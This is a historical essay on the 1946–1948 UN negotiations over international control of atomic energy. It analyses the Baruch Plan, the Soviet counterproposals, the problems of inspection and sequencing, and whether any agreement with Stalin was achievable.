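Henry Wallace objected to the stages in a letter to Truman on 23 July 1946. He also had doubts about the veto clause, as did Acheson. Wallace's department published the letter on 18 September because it seemed about to leak, according to *Wallace Again*, a newspaper report from Washington.

In a passage that Zaidi and Dafoe quote, Wallace compared the talks to a card game in which Moscow held just two cards. The Americans did not know how far Soviet atomic work had got or how much uranium and thorium the Soviets had. The United States had a stockpile of bombs, working plants, long-range bombers and bases covering half the globe. Yet it was asking Moscow to show both its cards at once, after which the Americans would decide whether to go on playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States would give up so little in the early stages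 that it could abandon the plan and lose almost nothing.

Wallace overstated his case in one respect. Baruch had proposed that the treaty itself fix the stages, or at least the means of moving from one to the next, so the United States would have had no legal right to stop whenever it liked. But it would still have had the bombs and the plants, and nobody could have forced it to continue.

Baruch was angry about the letter and told reporters on 2 October that it was either "misinformation or complete distortion". Wallace replied that Baruch's inflexible stance had created the impasse, as the editors' notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt* (1946) recount. Wallace was already out of office by then because Truman had demanded his resignation on 20 September in a wider quarrel over policy towards Russia.

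The Americans' better answer was that disarming before controls worked would reward cheating. If the United States relied on a promise and destroyed its bombs, a government that secretly kept working on its own could end up with the only bombs in the world. Groves told the August meeting that it would not be difficult to hide any of the Oak Ridge processes in one of the larger American industrial plants, and a large Soviet factory could presumably have hidden them too. Truman had written to Baruch in July that "we should not under any circumstances throw away our gun" until the rest of the world could not arm. In October Baruch asked publicly why America alone should disarm for the sake of good will.

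This is a sound reply to the Soviet proposal, but it does not fully answer Wallace's objection. He asked Truman to negotiate a treaty with a definite sequence of events, not to give up the bombs at the start. One can accept that controls must come before disarmament and still think the Soviets were owed something in return for the survey.

The smallest concession the United States could offer was a halt in production. In *The “Immediate Cessation of Bomb Manufacture” (1946)*, Wellerstein (2012) describes a secret memorandum of 4 October 1946 in which Tolman, Baruch's scientific adviser, considered whether the United States should stop making bombs at once. Tolman thought a halt would not satisfy the Soviets, who would say that the Americans were still making bombs in secret or already had plenty. He also thought that resuming production later would seriously harm international relations.

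Wellerstein adds, in reply to a reader, that the United States had no fully assembled bombs through 1947. A halt would have made little military difference as long as the country kept producing the explosive material. But the Soviets could not have verified a halt, and one that gave up so little would not have shown much about American intentions. A halt that also covered the material would have been a larger concession, and inspectors at Oak Ridge and Hanford could have confirmed it. But the United States would then have opened its plants before the Soviet Union had opened anything.

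### A model of the dilemma

A simple model shows how much trust the American order required. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose that a rival values working international control at 4 more than an arms race. To get it, the rival must first reveal its mines and atomic sites. If the leader then withdraws, the rival is back in the arms race, but it is worse off by 6 because the leader now knows what to watch, block or bomb. Let q be the probability, in the rival's judgement, that the leader will complete all the stages. The rival accepts if its expected gain is at least as large as its expected loss:

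4q ≥ 6(1 − q)

This gives q ≥ 0.6, so a rival that thinks the leader has an even chance of finishing will refuse, even though it sincerely wants international control.

If the rival loses only 2 from early disclosure, the condition becomes 4q ≥ 2(1 − q), and the threshold falls to one third. The rival would now accept, even with the same doubts about the leader. Negotiators might reduce the loss by asking for less sensitive information at the start, or by having the leader give up something of similar value at the same time.

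The length of the transition also matters, because the risk that the leader backs out accumulates each year. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 10 per cent chance each year that the leader will change its mind, perhaps because of an election. Over the five years that Groves considered the minimum, the chance that the leader completes the transition is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 0.59, just below the threshold of 0.6.

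The leader faces a similar choice. It gains from control if the rival is honest, but if it disarms first and the rival has a hidden programme, it may lose its security altogether. It will therefore disarm first only if it is very confident that nothing is hidden, and the more it stands to lose, the more confident it must be. A survey would raise its confidence, so it wants one early, but the survey also exposes the rival. Moving the survey earlier reduces the trust the leader needs and increases the trust the rival needs, while moving it later does the opposite.

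Reordering the same large concessions therefore does not help much. Splitting them into smaller ones, made in turn, might help more, because each side would risk little at a time and could revise its opinion of the other after each step. For example, the authority might have surveyed one Soviet region while the United States put one plant under inspection. But some concessions are hard to divide, since a country that reveals the location of its only plutonium reactor has already given away most of what matters about it.

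### Why a promise was not enough

The United States could have promised to complete every stage, and in a sense Baruch did. Such a promise raises what international relations scholars call a commitment problem, in which two states can find a bargain that both prefer to conflict, but one of them would later have reason to break it. The political scientist James Fearon set out the idea in his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*. No court can compel a great power to keep an agreement the way a court can enforce a private contract. The problem is worst when the bargain itself, or just the passage of time, makes one side stronger.

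Under the American stages, once the survey was complete, the United States would have known more about the Soviet Union and still had its bombs, so it could have asked for better terms or stopped. Truman may have intended to continue, but he could not bind the president or the Congress of 1951. The Soviets could not offer much assurance either. Even if they had signed in good faith, once the authority had built plants on their soil and trained people to run them, a later Soviet government could have expelled the authority's staff and been better placed to make bombs than it was in 1946.

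Information makes the problem worse because nobody can take it back once it is disclosed. If the agreement collapses, a government can take back its impounded bombs or build new ones to replace those it dismantled, but it cannot make another government forget where its mines are. The Soviets could not have moved their ore deposits, though they might have moved a factory at great expense.

The Americans worried about the information they would disclose. Barnard and colleagues admitted that a country acting in bad faith could use the early disclosures to speed up a weapons programme. They thought the theory might save a rival a year or so, or possibly no significant time, because the rival would still need many years to build the plants. In December 1945, a committee of seven Manhattan Project scientists had sorted a list of secrets into those the government should release at once, those it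 should release eventually, and those it should keep until there was international control. Barnard and colleagues checked this list and found that the UNAEC's delegates would need nothing from the last group for the talks, and only about a third of the middle one.

So the two countries' early disclosures would have been very unequal. The United States would have revealed theory while keeping the plants and practical experience that made the theory useful. Time's *International Heads Up*, an article from the first months of the debate, also said that the plants and engineering know-how would remain an advantage once the secret was out. The Soviet Union would have revealed the locations of its raw materials and perhaps of its plants. Barnard and colleagues warned against too much American caution, since an authority that received too little information might never get started, but they did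 not discuss what the Soviet Union would give up in the survey.

### How long the monopoly would last

An American who expected the monopoly to end soon had a strong reason to trade it away before it became worthless. An official memorandum of 1946, which the Department of State later published, used this reasoning to argue that American preeminence would wane, so the United States should take all possible action before other nations had atomic weapons. Someone who expected the monopoly to last for decades would have seen the same trade as a huge sacrifice.

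American experts disagreed widely about how soon other countries could catch up. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Bush and Conant wrote in September 1944 that it could happen within four years. Groves thought it might take up to twenty. Barnard and colleagues called these differences valid, and their own range of five to twenty years was wide enough to support either policy. Many members of the public believed that the bomb depended on a single secret. Zaidi and Dafoe note that Groves and other opponents of international control encouraged this idea. If there had been one secret, good security might have preserved the monopoly indefinitely.

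The uranium supply gave Groves a better reason for his confidence. In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill set up the Combined Development Trust, chaired by Groves, to buy up uranium and thorium in other countries. Its main source was the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, which had the richest ore then known. Groves believed that the Soviet Union had little good ore and would therefore take a long time to build a bomb.

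Bush and Conant had advised in 1944 that the United States could not monopolise the raw materials. They were right, because a government that badly wants a bomb will use poor ore if it cannot get rich ore. The Soviets mined in Central Asia, eastern Germany and Czechoslovakia, and in 1945 their search teams found about 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany. Groves told the August 1946 meeting that countries would be under great pressure to find every source and work low-grade deposits, and that somebody might one day extract uranium from the ocean. He meant commercial quotas under the future authority, but the point also applied to his own attempt to corner the supply.

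The purchases also fit poorly with a proposal to put all uranium under an international authority. Buying ore was a sensible precaution in case the talks failed, but a Soviet official who knew of it could reasonably have thought the United States less likely to finish the stages.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima and less than a year later than Bush and Conant had forecast. Zaidi and Dafoe write that the test surprised most American intelligence and military planners. If these planners had expected it, more of them might have wanted an agreement in 1946. But some had other reasons to refuse one, because they thought even a short monopoly gave the United States diplomatic power and that the country needed the bomb to defend Europe for as long as war with the Soviets was possible.

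A short monopoly gave the United States more reason to offer international control, but it also made the Soviets less willing to accept it. As their own bomb came closer, an arms race looked less bad to them. In the model, if international control is worth only 2 more to the rival than an arms race, and the loss from disclosure stays at 6, the threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.75. According to *Wallace Again*, Wallace accepted that the Soviets might prefer to stall until they were equal in atomic weapons, but he still wanted the United States to seek an accord.

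### Waiting and preventive war

The United States could also keep its bombs, make more, and wait. This required no Senate vote or trust in anyone, and the United States could negotiate at length in the meantime. Groves argued at the August meeting that if the Americans were open and patient and the Russians still refused, the United States could be sure of support from the world, and especially from American scientists, for whatever it then had to do. He thought the alternative to a unanimous agreement was "nothing at all". Eberstadt did not want to discuss another plan, because people might conclude that the first one had been a pretext for an atomic alliance against Russia.

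Waiting meant that the monopoly would end before the United States had gained anything from it, and some people concluded that the country should use its advantage while it had one. Wallace told Truman in his July letter that one school of military thinking favoured a preventive war on Russia before it had atomic bombs. Groves had come close to this view in a January 1946 paper, where he wrote that a truly realistic America would let only firm and trusted allies make atomic weapons, and would destroy the capacity of any other country that tried. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the Western powers to press the Soviet Union to accept international control, under threat of war if necessary.

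Some American officials still advocated preventive war after the United States lost its atomic monopoly. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, suggested in a speech that the country start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the government disowned the speech. Soon afterwards the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, for telling a newspaper that he could break up the Soviet atomic plants within a week if ordered to. Truman said in a broadcast that September that Americans did not believe in preventive war.

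Wallace called the idea immoral and stupid. He argued that even if American bombers destroyed the main Soviet cities, the Red Army would promptly occupy continental Europe, and the United States would then have to decide whether to bomb the cities of its friends. He thought only a dictatorship at home could carry out such a policy. The policy also faced practical obstacles, since in 1946 the United States had very few bombs, had sent most of its army home, and did not know where all the important Soviet plants were.

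A survey of Soviet mines and atomic sites early in the transition would have shown American officials where to attack while the United States still had its bombs. The officials wanted the survey because they could not plan a control system without it. But while prominent Americans were talking about destroying Soviet plants, Soviet leaders had good reason to think that revealing them would be very dangerous if the agreement failed.

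## The negotiations of 1946 to 1948

Baruch asked other countries to accept controls before the United States gave up its bombs. Five days later, on 19 June 1946, Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union that all countries should ban the bomb first and then work out how to enforce the ban. The UNAEC argued over these positions for two years. The two sides ended up closer than the UNAEC's failure suggests, mostly because the Soviet Union changed its position.

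### The Soviet proposal of June 1946

Gromyko brought a treaty ready to sign. Gromyko (1946), in *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*, proposed these terms:

- No country would use atomic weapons under any circumstances, and none would make or store them.
- Countries that had such weapons, finished or unfinished, would destroy them within three months of the treaty coming into force.
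- Any violation would be a grave crime against humanity. Each country would pass a law within six months to punish violators severely.
- The treaty would have no time limit, and any country could join.
- It would come into force once the Security Council had approved it and half the signatories had ratified it, including all five permanent members. It would then bind every country in the world.

The three months would not have started until all five permanent members had ratified, so the Soviet Union would have been bound too. But the United States would then have had to destroy its bombs, while the Soviet Union would only have had to promise not to make any.

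In the preamble, Gromyko compared his treaty to the existing bans on poison gas and bacteriological weapons. The comparison has some force, since the armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War largely did not use gas against each other. But the gas treaty banned only the use of gas, and both sides kept stocks so they could retaliate. Gromyko's treaty would have abolished stocks of atomic weapons, and with them the threat of retaliation. According to *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper report from July, the Dutch delegate Eelco van Kleffens listed older bans that had failed, including one on poisoning wells.

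The treaty proposed by the Soviet Union lacked any outside check. Soviet courts would have had to punish Soviet engineers who built a bomb on their own government's orders. Goldschmidt, who was scientific adviser to the French delegation, calls this the very opposite of international inspection in *A forerunner of the NPT?* The NPT is the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

Gromyko left the question of control for later study. The Australian delegation to the United Nations (1946) reported home that evening that he had proposed two committees. One would arrange the exchange of scientific information, including industrial methods and the locations of raw materials. The other would consider draft treaties such as his own, ways to police production, and sanctions. The first committee might have given the Americans some of the information they wanted from a uranium survey, but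 it would also have asked them for industrial methods that they meant to withhold until the authority needed them.

Gromyko also insisted on keeping the veto. He told the UNAEC that it should resist efforts to undermine unanimity in the Security Council, which Wu notes was his only direct response to the American plan. According to a newspaper report, he said in August that people greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control. The Security Council could impose sanctions if necessary, subject to the veto.

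### The technical committee

The UN Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) decided by majority vote, and a different country took the chair each month, according to its *Report to the Security Council* (1946). No country had a veto there, but a majority could not make any country sign a treaty. In July 1946 Gromyko told the committee working on a control plan that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals in whole or in part. The committee then put off its political discussions and asked a group of scientists whether effective control was possible.

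The scientists reported at the beginning of October. They found nothing in the available facts to suggest that effective control was technically impossible. This was a limited finding, because they had not designed a control system or shown that one would work. They had also set aside the question of what governments would accept. Their main contribution was to identify the points between the mine and the finished material that would need safeguards.

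The Soviet member of the group called the conclusions "hypothetical and conditional" because the information was incomplete. His reservation was reasonable, since most of the information came from what the American government had chosen to publish. But the finding made it harder to argue that control could not work, and the Soviet delegation still had no control plan of its own.

### Stalin, Molotov and inspection

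On 12 October the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, an adviser to the Soviet delegation, wrote to Molotov, the foreign minister, and to Lavrentii Beria, who oversaw the Soviet bomb project. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, an introduction to documents from Stalin's files, he complained that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and that it seemed to oppose the whole idea of verification. He urged it to be more active.

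On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. The next day Molotov proposed a general reduction of armaments to the UN General Assembly, with a ban on atomic weapons as the most important task. He attacked the Baruch Plan as a means of keeping the American monopoly, and warned that other countries might soon have atomic bombs too, "and perhaps something else". But his proposal still did not provide for control.

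Molotov did argue for openness elsewhere in the speech. The Soviet Union had asked all UN members to report where they kept troops and bases abroad, except in former enemy countries, and the Security Council had refused. The UN General Assembly's *Forty-second Plenary Meeting* (1946) records him asking what governments had to be afraid of, a question an American could also have asked him about Soviet uranium mines.

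American officials and newspapers soon pointed out that the Soviet proposal did not mention control. Molotov reported this criticism to Stalin, who was staying at Sochi, on 7 November in *Cable No. 198, Molotov to Druzhkov* (Molotov, 1946). Druzhkov was the name Stalin used in telegrams. Molotov suggested adding a fifth point to the proposal, calling for permanent international control under the Security Council, with special bodies to carry out inspections.

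Stalin agreed two days later. In *Incoming Cable No. 2030* (Stalin, 1946) he asked Molotov to separate control of atomic energy from control of other weapons. He thought that atomic control "can and should be constant", whereas inspectors of ordinary disarmament should leave once countries had reduced their forces, because keeping them there would not benefit the Soviet Union. He preferred to attach the American proposal on control to the Soviet one and call the result a "Russian-American proposal", but left the choice to Molotov.

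Molotov then drafted a text with two control commissions, a temporary one for ordinary weapons and a permanent one for the atomic ban. Before making the text public, he advised leaving out the words that showed the first commission to be temporary, because they would make the Soviet position easier to criticise (Molotov, 1946, *Cable Nos. 423-424*). Stalin agreed on 27 November (Stalin, 1946, *Cable No. 2151*).

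The cables show that the Soviet leaders added inspection at least partly to answer bad publicity. But Stalin's remark that atomic control should be permanent was not meant for foreign readers, since he made it in a secret message to Molotov, his foreign minister. Neither man discussed what inspectors would be allowed to see, and Molotov noted that the Soviets would need more specific proposals if the Assembly adopted the point.

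For a few weeks the American and Soviet governments cooperated on disarmament in general. Stalin accepted an American draft resolution as a basis for agreement, Molotov got most of his changes included, and the General Assembly passed the resolution unanimously on 14 December.

### The vote of 30 December 1946

Meanwhile, Baruch was pressing the UNAEC to adopt the principles of his plan by the end of the year. Gromyko sent Moscow the text that Baruch had submitted on 5 December (Gromyko, 1946, *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*). Baruch wanted a single treaty that made the ban on atomic weapons part of a complete control system. He argued that a ban alone could not ensure that countries used atomic energy only for peaceful purposes.

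He also proposed that the UNAEC supervise the transition and decide when each stage was complete. This partly addressed Wallace's complaint about a hidden American veto, since the United States would have had only one of twelve votes. But most other members usually sided with the United States, so the Soviet Union could not have counted on them to declare a stage complete over American objections.

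Gromyko had stopped taking part in the discussions on 17 December, saying he needed more time to study the text. When a drafting committee met ten days later, his delegation still did not take part. The committee agreed on everything except the passages about the veto.

*U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reports that when the full Commission met on 30 December, Gromyko called for the removal of the veto clause but agreed that the inspection bodies should decide by majority "in appropriate cases". The Soviet Union was therefore willing to give up the veto over the inspectors' daily work while keeping it over punishment. The Dutch delegate suggested voting on the veto clauses separately, which would have shown how much the members agreed on, but he did not press the idea. The Commission adopted the whole report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland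 abstaining.

Accounts differ about the date of the vote, and some confuse the Commission with the Security Council. The UNAEC voted on 30 December. The printed report and the letter that sent it to the Security Council are both dated 31 December, the deadline the Commission had set itself. This is probably why OSTI puts the vote a day late. The Security Council received the report but did not approve it.

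Kihss was too hopeful when he wrote that the veto over punishments was the only major disagreement. The report also called for an international agency to run the most important plants. Gromyko's abstention did not mean that he accepted the rest of the report, because he had asked to reconsider the American proposals item by item.

### The Soviet inspection plan of 1947

Baruch resigned after the vote, and Frederic Osborn, a corporate executive, took over the American side of the talks. In February 1947 the Soviet delegate told the UN Security Council that the report was one-sided and would give one country a monopoly. The Council sent the matter back to the UNAEC in March. By then Oppenheimer wanted the United States to break off the talks because he thought the Soviets would never give up their secrecy.

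The Soviets offered twelve amendments to the report, which the UNAEC did not accept. On 11 June 1947 Gromyko presented a plan of his own for an International Control Commission. Every country would keep its mines and plants, and the new commission would inspect them. Its members would be the same countries as those on the UNAEC, and it would recruit its inspectors internationally. They would have the right to:

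- enter any facility that mined, produced, stored or used atomic materials;
- check accounts and stocks, and weigh and analyse the materials;
- ask any government for information and explanations;
- carry out special investigations when they suspected a violation of the ban.

The commission could also set technical rules for the plants and do research on peaceful uses. If it found a violation, it would recommend measures to the Security Council. Countries would be free to do any research that had a peaceful purpose.

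Gromyko had now specified in writing what Molotov's fifth point had left vague. The Soviet Union had only Poland on its side in the UNAEC, so his choice of members would give the control body a Western majority. The Soviet Union was offering to let that body inspect its plants, provided that the majority could not own them or order punishment.

Goldschmidt wrote to colleagues in Paris the next day that the proposal deserved to be called a plan. He thought it had raised the chance of general agreement from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty, and that it would have had great influence a year earlier.

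The UNAEC gave the Soviet plan only a few meetings, and the majority never treated it as a basis for negotiation. In reply to a written list of British questions, the Soviets ruled out permanent inspectors at a plant, because continuous inspection "would cease to be inspection and become supervision and management". They also held that the treaty banning atomic weapons must be in force before countries concluded the treaty on control.

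Experts from Canada, China, France and Britain wrote a joint statement raising four main objections to the plan. Goldschmidt, who helped write it, later regretted that he and his colleagues had not explored a compromise.

**The Soviet plan would not prevent diversion.** An inspector who visits a plant every few months has to rely on the operators' records for the time in between. If the operators remove plutonium in March and adjust the records, an inspector who visits in June may find nothing wrong. More frequent visits would have reduced this problem, and the Soviets had said that the intervals could vary. But they would not allow inspectors to stay at the plants, which would have been the most direct solution.

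**The plan offered no effective way to find secret plants.** Inspectors could investigate if they had a suspicion, but the plan provided no general survey of the country that might give them one. They might still have noticed, for example, that a declared mine produced more ore than the declared plants used, but a secret plant supplied by its own secret mine would have left no such discrepancy.

**It provided no prompt enforcement.** The commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. This is true, but Acheson's objection to Baruch's veto clause also applies to the majority's own plan.

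The Soviet proposal would have banned atomic weapons before setting up international control. The experts thought it completely unrealistic to expect a country to give up its atomic weapons without assurance that nobody else could make them. This objection was about the order of the steps, so the two sides could in principle have changed the order and kept the rest of the proposal.

The UNAEC rejected the Soviet plan on 5 April 1948 by nine votes to two. It had eleven members that year because Canada had won a seat on the Security Council and no longer needed an extra seat on the commission. The Ukrainian Soviet Republic had replaced Poland.

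### The majority plan and quotas

While the Soviet plan was pending, the other countries developed the American proposal into a detailed scheme that became known as the majority plan. They did most of this work in the UNAEC's second report, of September 1947. Ten members approved the report, Poland abstained, and this time the Soviet Union voted against it.

The plan kept international ownership of mined uranium and the dangerous plants, and gave the agency the right to search anywhere for secret work. Goldschmidt recalls that the Western experts came to believe in international ownership more firmly than most of their governments did. The Americans knew the work was unrealistic, since they never considered carrying out the plan without the Soviet Union.

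The main addition to Baruch's proposal was a set of quotas on how much ore each country mined, how much nuclear fuel the plants on its territory produced and how much atomic power it generated. The quotas would serve much the same purpose as the strategic balance in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, since no country would have much more material within reach than its rivals.

Quotas might also have made inspection easier if countries had kept their own plants. Suppose a country may mine 1,000 tonnes of ore a year and inspectors find that it has mined 3,000. They can report a violation without proving what the extra ore was for. But they must be able to measure the output, and somebody has to set the quotas, which a Soviet planner would have seen as foreigners deciding how much atomic power his country could have.

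By late 1948, someone on the Soviet side may have wanted to use quotas as an alternative to ownership. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Draft Directive on the Establishment of a Quota System for Atomic Production* (1948) warns Soviet delegates that it is a mistake to see quotas as a way of fighting the ownership plan. The delegates could discuss quotas to learn what other countries thought, but could not agree to any before a ban on atomic weapons. The directive, which somebody marked as approved in November, gives two reasons:

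- Quotas would not stop the United States and Britain from using atomic energy for war.
- Quotas would give them a reason to demand an international control body, which they would turn against the Soviet Union as long as they had many bombs and there was no ban.

The argument about a control body applies to any inspection before disarmament, including the kind Gromyko had proposed. The Soviet Union could accept such inspection only together with a ban on atomic weapons.

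### Deadlock and the end of the Commission

In May 1948, after more than 200 meetings of the Commission and its committees, the UNAEC reported an impasse and asked to suspend its work. Wu dates this third report to 7 May and Goldschmidt to 17 May. The UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Meeting* (1948) records that the chairman sent it to the Council on 26 May. That summer the Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution that would have approved all three reports.

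The question then went to the General Assembly, where no country had a veto. The Soviet Union made its last important change to its position there in the autumn. It stopped insisting that the ban come first and proposed that the treaties on prohibition and control take effect at the same time.

This removed the most obvious obstacle only on paper. Gromyko's original terms gave the United States three months to destroy its bombs, whereas a control system would have taken years to set up. The sequencing dilemma remained unless the treaties also specified how much inspection had to be completed before the United States destroyed its bombs.

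On 4 November 1948 the General Assembly approved the majority plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions. Wu thinks the vote was more useful as propaganda than as a step towards agreement, because the resolution bound nobody. The Assembly also asked the six permanent members of the UNAEC (the five great powers and Canada) to see whether they could find a basis for agreement.

The six permanent members were still divided when they approved the United Nations' *Interim Report on the Consultations of the Six Permanent Members* (1949) on 24 October 1949, a month after Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. In November the General Assembly agreed to suspend the UNAEC's work. In December 1950 the Soviet Union proposed a draft resolution, the United Nations' *International Control of Atomic Energy* (1950), asking for the work to resume. The Assembly instead replaced the UNAEC with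 a Disarmament Commission in January 1952.

The Soviet Union had changed its position on inspection, the veto over inspectors' decisions and the order of the two treaties. The majority had conceded that countries could own uranium still in the ground and had let the UNAEC judge the stages, but it had also added quotas. Neither side had changed its position on who should own the plants or on the veto over punishment.

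| Issue | United States, June 1946 | Majority plan, late 1948 | Soviet Union, June 1946 | Soviet Union, late 1948 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Follows once control works | The same, as part of one treaty | Immediate treaty; bombs destroyed within three months | Still the main demand, now with a separate control treaty |
| Ownership | Authority manages dangerous plants and has "dominion" over raw materials | Agency owns mined uranium and dangerous plants; countries own ore in the ground and have quotas | No international ownership | No international ownership; willing to discuss quotas but not to accept them before a ban |
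| Inspection | Broad access for the authority's staff | Broad access, including searches for secret work | None in the treaty; a committee would study control | Periodic visits, and special investigations on suspicion |
| Veto | None to protect a violator | None to protect a violator | Kept | Kept for punishment; inspection bodies decide by majority |
| Order | Control by stages, bombs given up last | The same, with the UNAEC judging when each stage is complete | Ban first, control later | Both treaties come into force together |

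## Why the Soviet Union refused, and whether agreement was possible

The Soviet Union made several concessions between 1946 and 1948 but still rejected the majority plan. Historians disagree about whether Stalin ever wanted an agreement. American decisions in 1946, including the faulty terms Baruch offered, could have mattered a great deal, but only if Stalin might have accepted different terms.

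### Stalin's decision to build the bomb

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, the Soviet leadership created a Special Committee under Beria to build an atomic bomb as quickly as possible. Stalin was reacting to the bomb rather than to American terms, since the United States had not yet proposed any form of international control. The historian David Holloway writes in *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima* that Stalin and his circle saw the bombing as a move against the Soviet Union, and that they already expected the war with Japan to end quickly.

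Zaidi and Dafoe cite one historian's estimate that the Soviet programme cost more in absolute terms than the American one. They also credit Carl Shulman with pointing out that Soviet output in 1946 was roughly 14 times the cost of the Manhattan Project. A Soviet programme of the same cost would have used about 7 per cent of one year's output, spread over several years, while the country was rebuilding after the war. Stalin evidently wanted the bomb very much, but he chose to build it when only the Americans had one, so the cost does not show what he would have done if they had given theirs up.

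The most direct testimony comes from Gromyko, who presented the Soviet case. About forty years later, he said he was sure that Stalin would never have abandoned the Soviet bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would keep the American ones. The Wilson Center takes the remark from a book that Gromyko's son published in 2009. Gromyko may not have known what Stalin would have accepted, because Stalin largely decided atomic policy alone and gave his diplomats little freedom. Gromyko's mention of Truman also suggests that Stalin refused partly because he expected the Americans to keep their bombs, since Truman's intentions would not have mattered if Stalin had wanted a bomb regardless.

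An American document from the time of the talks supports Gromyko's main claim. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, told Baruch's aide Franklin Lindsay that his government was not interested in the American proposals and wanted to pursue its own policies without "interference or control from the outside". The Department of Energy history calls this one of the rare recorded private exchanges between the two sides. Sobolev may have been bargaining, and a week after Lindsay reported the conversation, Stalin publicly endorsed strict international control. Still, Sobolev had no obvious reason to make his government sound less cooperative than it was.

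### Inspectors, majorities and the order of concessions

Another reason Soviet leaders refused was their fear that inspectors would show the Americans where to attack. The fear was reasonable because, as Zaidi and Dafoe report, American planners in the late 1940s had so little intelligence about the Soviet Union that they had immense difficulty choosing targets there.

Inspectors might also have weakened the regime by bringing foreigners into a closed society, and historians believe that Stalin opposed foreign missions of any kind on Soviet soil. If he mainly feared an attack on his plants, he could have admitted inspectors once the American bombs were gone, but American disarmament would not have eased a fear of foreign influence.

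The Soviet offers are better explained by fear of attack. In his 1946 cables, Stalin accepted permanent atomic inspection as part of a ban on the bomb. In 1948 Moscow warned its delegates against a control body while the West still had many bombs and there was no ban. But Stalin risked little by offering inspection on terms the Americans were almost certain to reject, so the offers are weak evidence of how many inspectors he would have let in.

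The Soviets also expected Western countries to control any international authority. Skobeltsyn, the physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, noted in 1946 that such a body would be "in reality, probably… American". This worry predated the Baruch Plan. In Moscow in December 1945, Molotov had insisted on putting the UNAEC under the Security Council, where his government had a veto. Baruch's clause on the veto therefore aggravated an existing objection, but that objection was probably not decisive, because the inspectorate that Gromyko himself proposed in 1947 would have had a Western majority.

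The order of concessions in the American plan was easy for the Soviet press to criticize. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, *Pravda* asked in its first detailed attack on the plan why the United States could keep making bombs through most of the transition. The question was fair, but there is little evidence that an American offer to stop production would have changed Stalin's mind. After talking to Sobolev, Lindsay concluded that a halt would in "no way induce the Russians" to accept inspection. Tolman had advised Baruch's team earlier that month that a halt would not satisfy the Soviets.

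Stalin also wanted to stop the United States from gaining anything by its atomic monopoly. *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…* (Pechatnov, 1999) describes the cables he sent to Molotov at the London conference of September 1945. Both men began the conference with some optimism about reaching agreement with the Allies. But Stalin thought the best way to devalue the American bomb was to be especially tough, and he told Molotov not to fear ending the conference without major decisions. This view would have given Stalin a reason to resist any American proposal, because accepting it might look like giving in to pressure.

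This motive could also explain why the Soviets made concessions even if they did not want an agreement. Holloway, who wrote the Wilson Center introduction to the later cables, thinks it made sense for Stalin to criticise the Baruch Plan and present a coherent alternative. He warns that the care Stalin and Molotov took over their position does not mean they thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. Stalin could also hope to gain useful information, since he had decided to copy the American method of making bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe write that he saw "scientific exchange" as a way to extract knowledge from the United States.

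### What "achievable" could mean

People who argue about whether agreement was achievable often have different agreements in mind:

- **The plan as offered.** The Soviet Union accepts Baruch's terms of June 1946 more or less as they stood.
- **A better plan.** The two sides still abolish atomic weapons and put the dangerous plants under some form of international control, but they exchange concessions more evenly and perhaps leave the veto alone.
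- **A limited agreement.** Both sides keep their atomic programmes but slow the race, for example by limiting production or banning tests.

The Soviet reasons for refusing count against these agreements to different degrees.

| Reason for refusal | Plan as offered | A better plan | A limited agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalin wanted a bomb | Rules it out | Rules it out, unless he would have traded his programme for American disarmament | Leaves room if the Soviet Union may build some bombs |
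| Inspectors would expose plants and the regime | Serious, because the survey comes early | Less serious if the Americans disarm at the same time, though the regime is still exposed | Depends on the limit; outsiders can detect a test without inspectors |
| The West would have a majority | Serious, because the authority runs plants and no veto protects a violator | Less serious if the treaty closely limits the authority's powers | Minor, because no powerful authority is needed |
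| The Soviets give up information before the Americans give up bombs | Serious | Negotiators could reduce the problem but not remove it | Minor if neither side has to disarm |

Even a limited agreement, which looks easiest in the table, would have been difficult in 1946, when the United States had about nine bombs and the Soviet Union had none. A freeze on production would have preserved the American monopoly, so the Soviets had no reason to accept one. An equal ceiling of 20 bombs each would have let the Soviet Union build 20 while the United States built another 11, and Congress would have been unlikely to approve that. A test ban would not have prevented a Soviet uranium bomb, since the Americans had dropped theirs on Hiroshima without testing the design first.

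Agreement may have been more likely once both sides had the bomb. In 1952 Vannevar Bush urged the American government to postpone its first test of a hydrogen device and try to agree with the Soviets that neither side would test one. Each side could have detected a violation from outside the other's territory, so Stalin would not have had to admit inspectors. The government went ahead with the test, and nobody knows how Stalin would have replied.

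### The case that no plan could have succeeded

Holloway's evidence supports the argument that the details of the American plan hardly mattered. Stalin launched his atomic programme before anyone made him an offer, continued it throughout the talks and, according to Gromyko, would never have given it up, as an agreement to abolish atomic weapons required.

According to Times Higher Education's review of *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that Truman had to approve a plan the Soviets would reject. In February 1946 the American public learned that Soviet spies had been stealing atomic information. After that, it would have been "political suicide" for Truman to consider any scheme that gave up the American atomic monopoly and relied on trusting the Soviet Union. The reviewer agrees, and adds that Moscow had no one like Stimson in Washington,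 who thought seriously about how to reach agreement.

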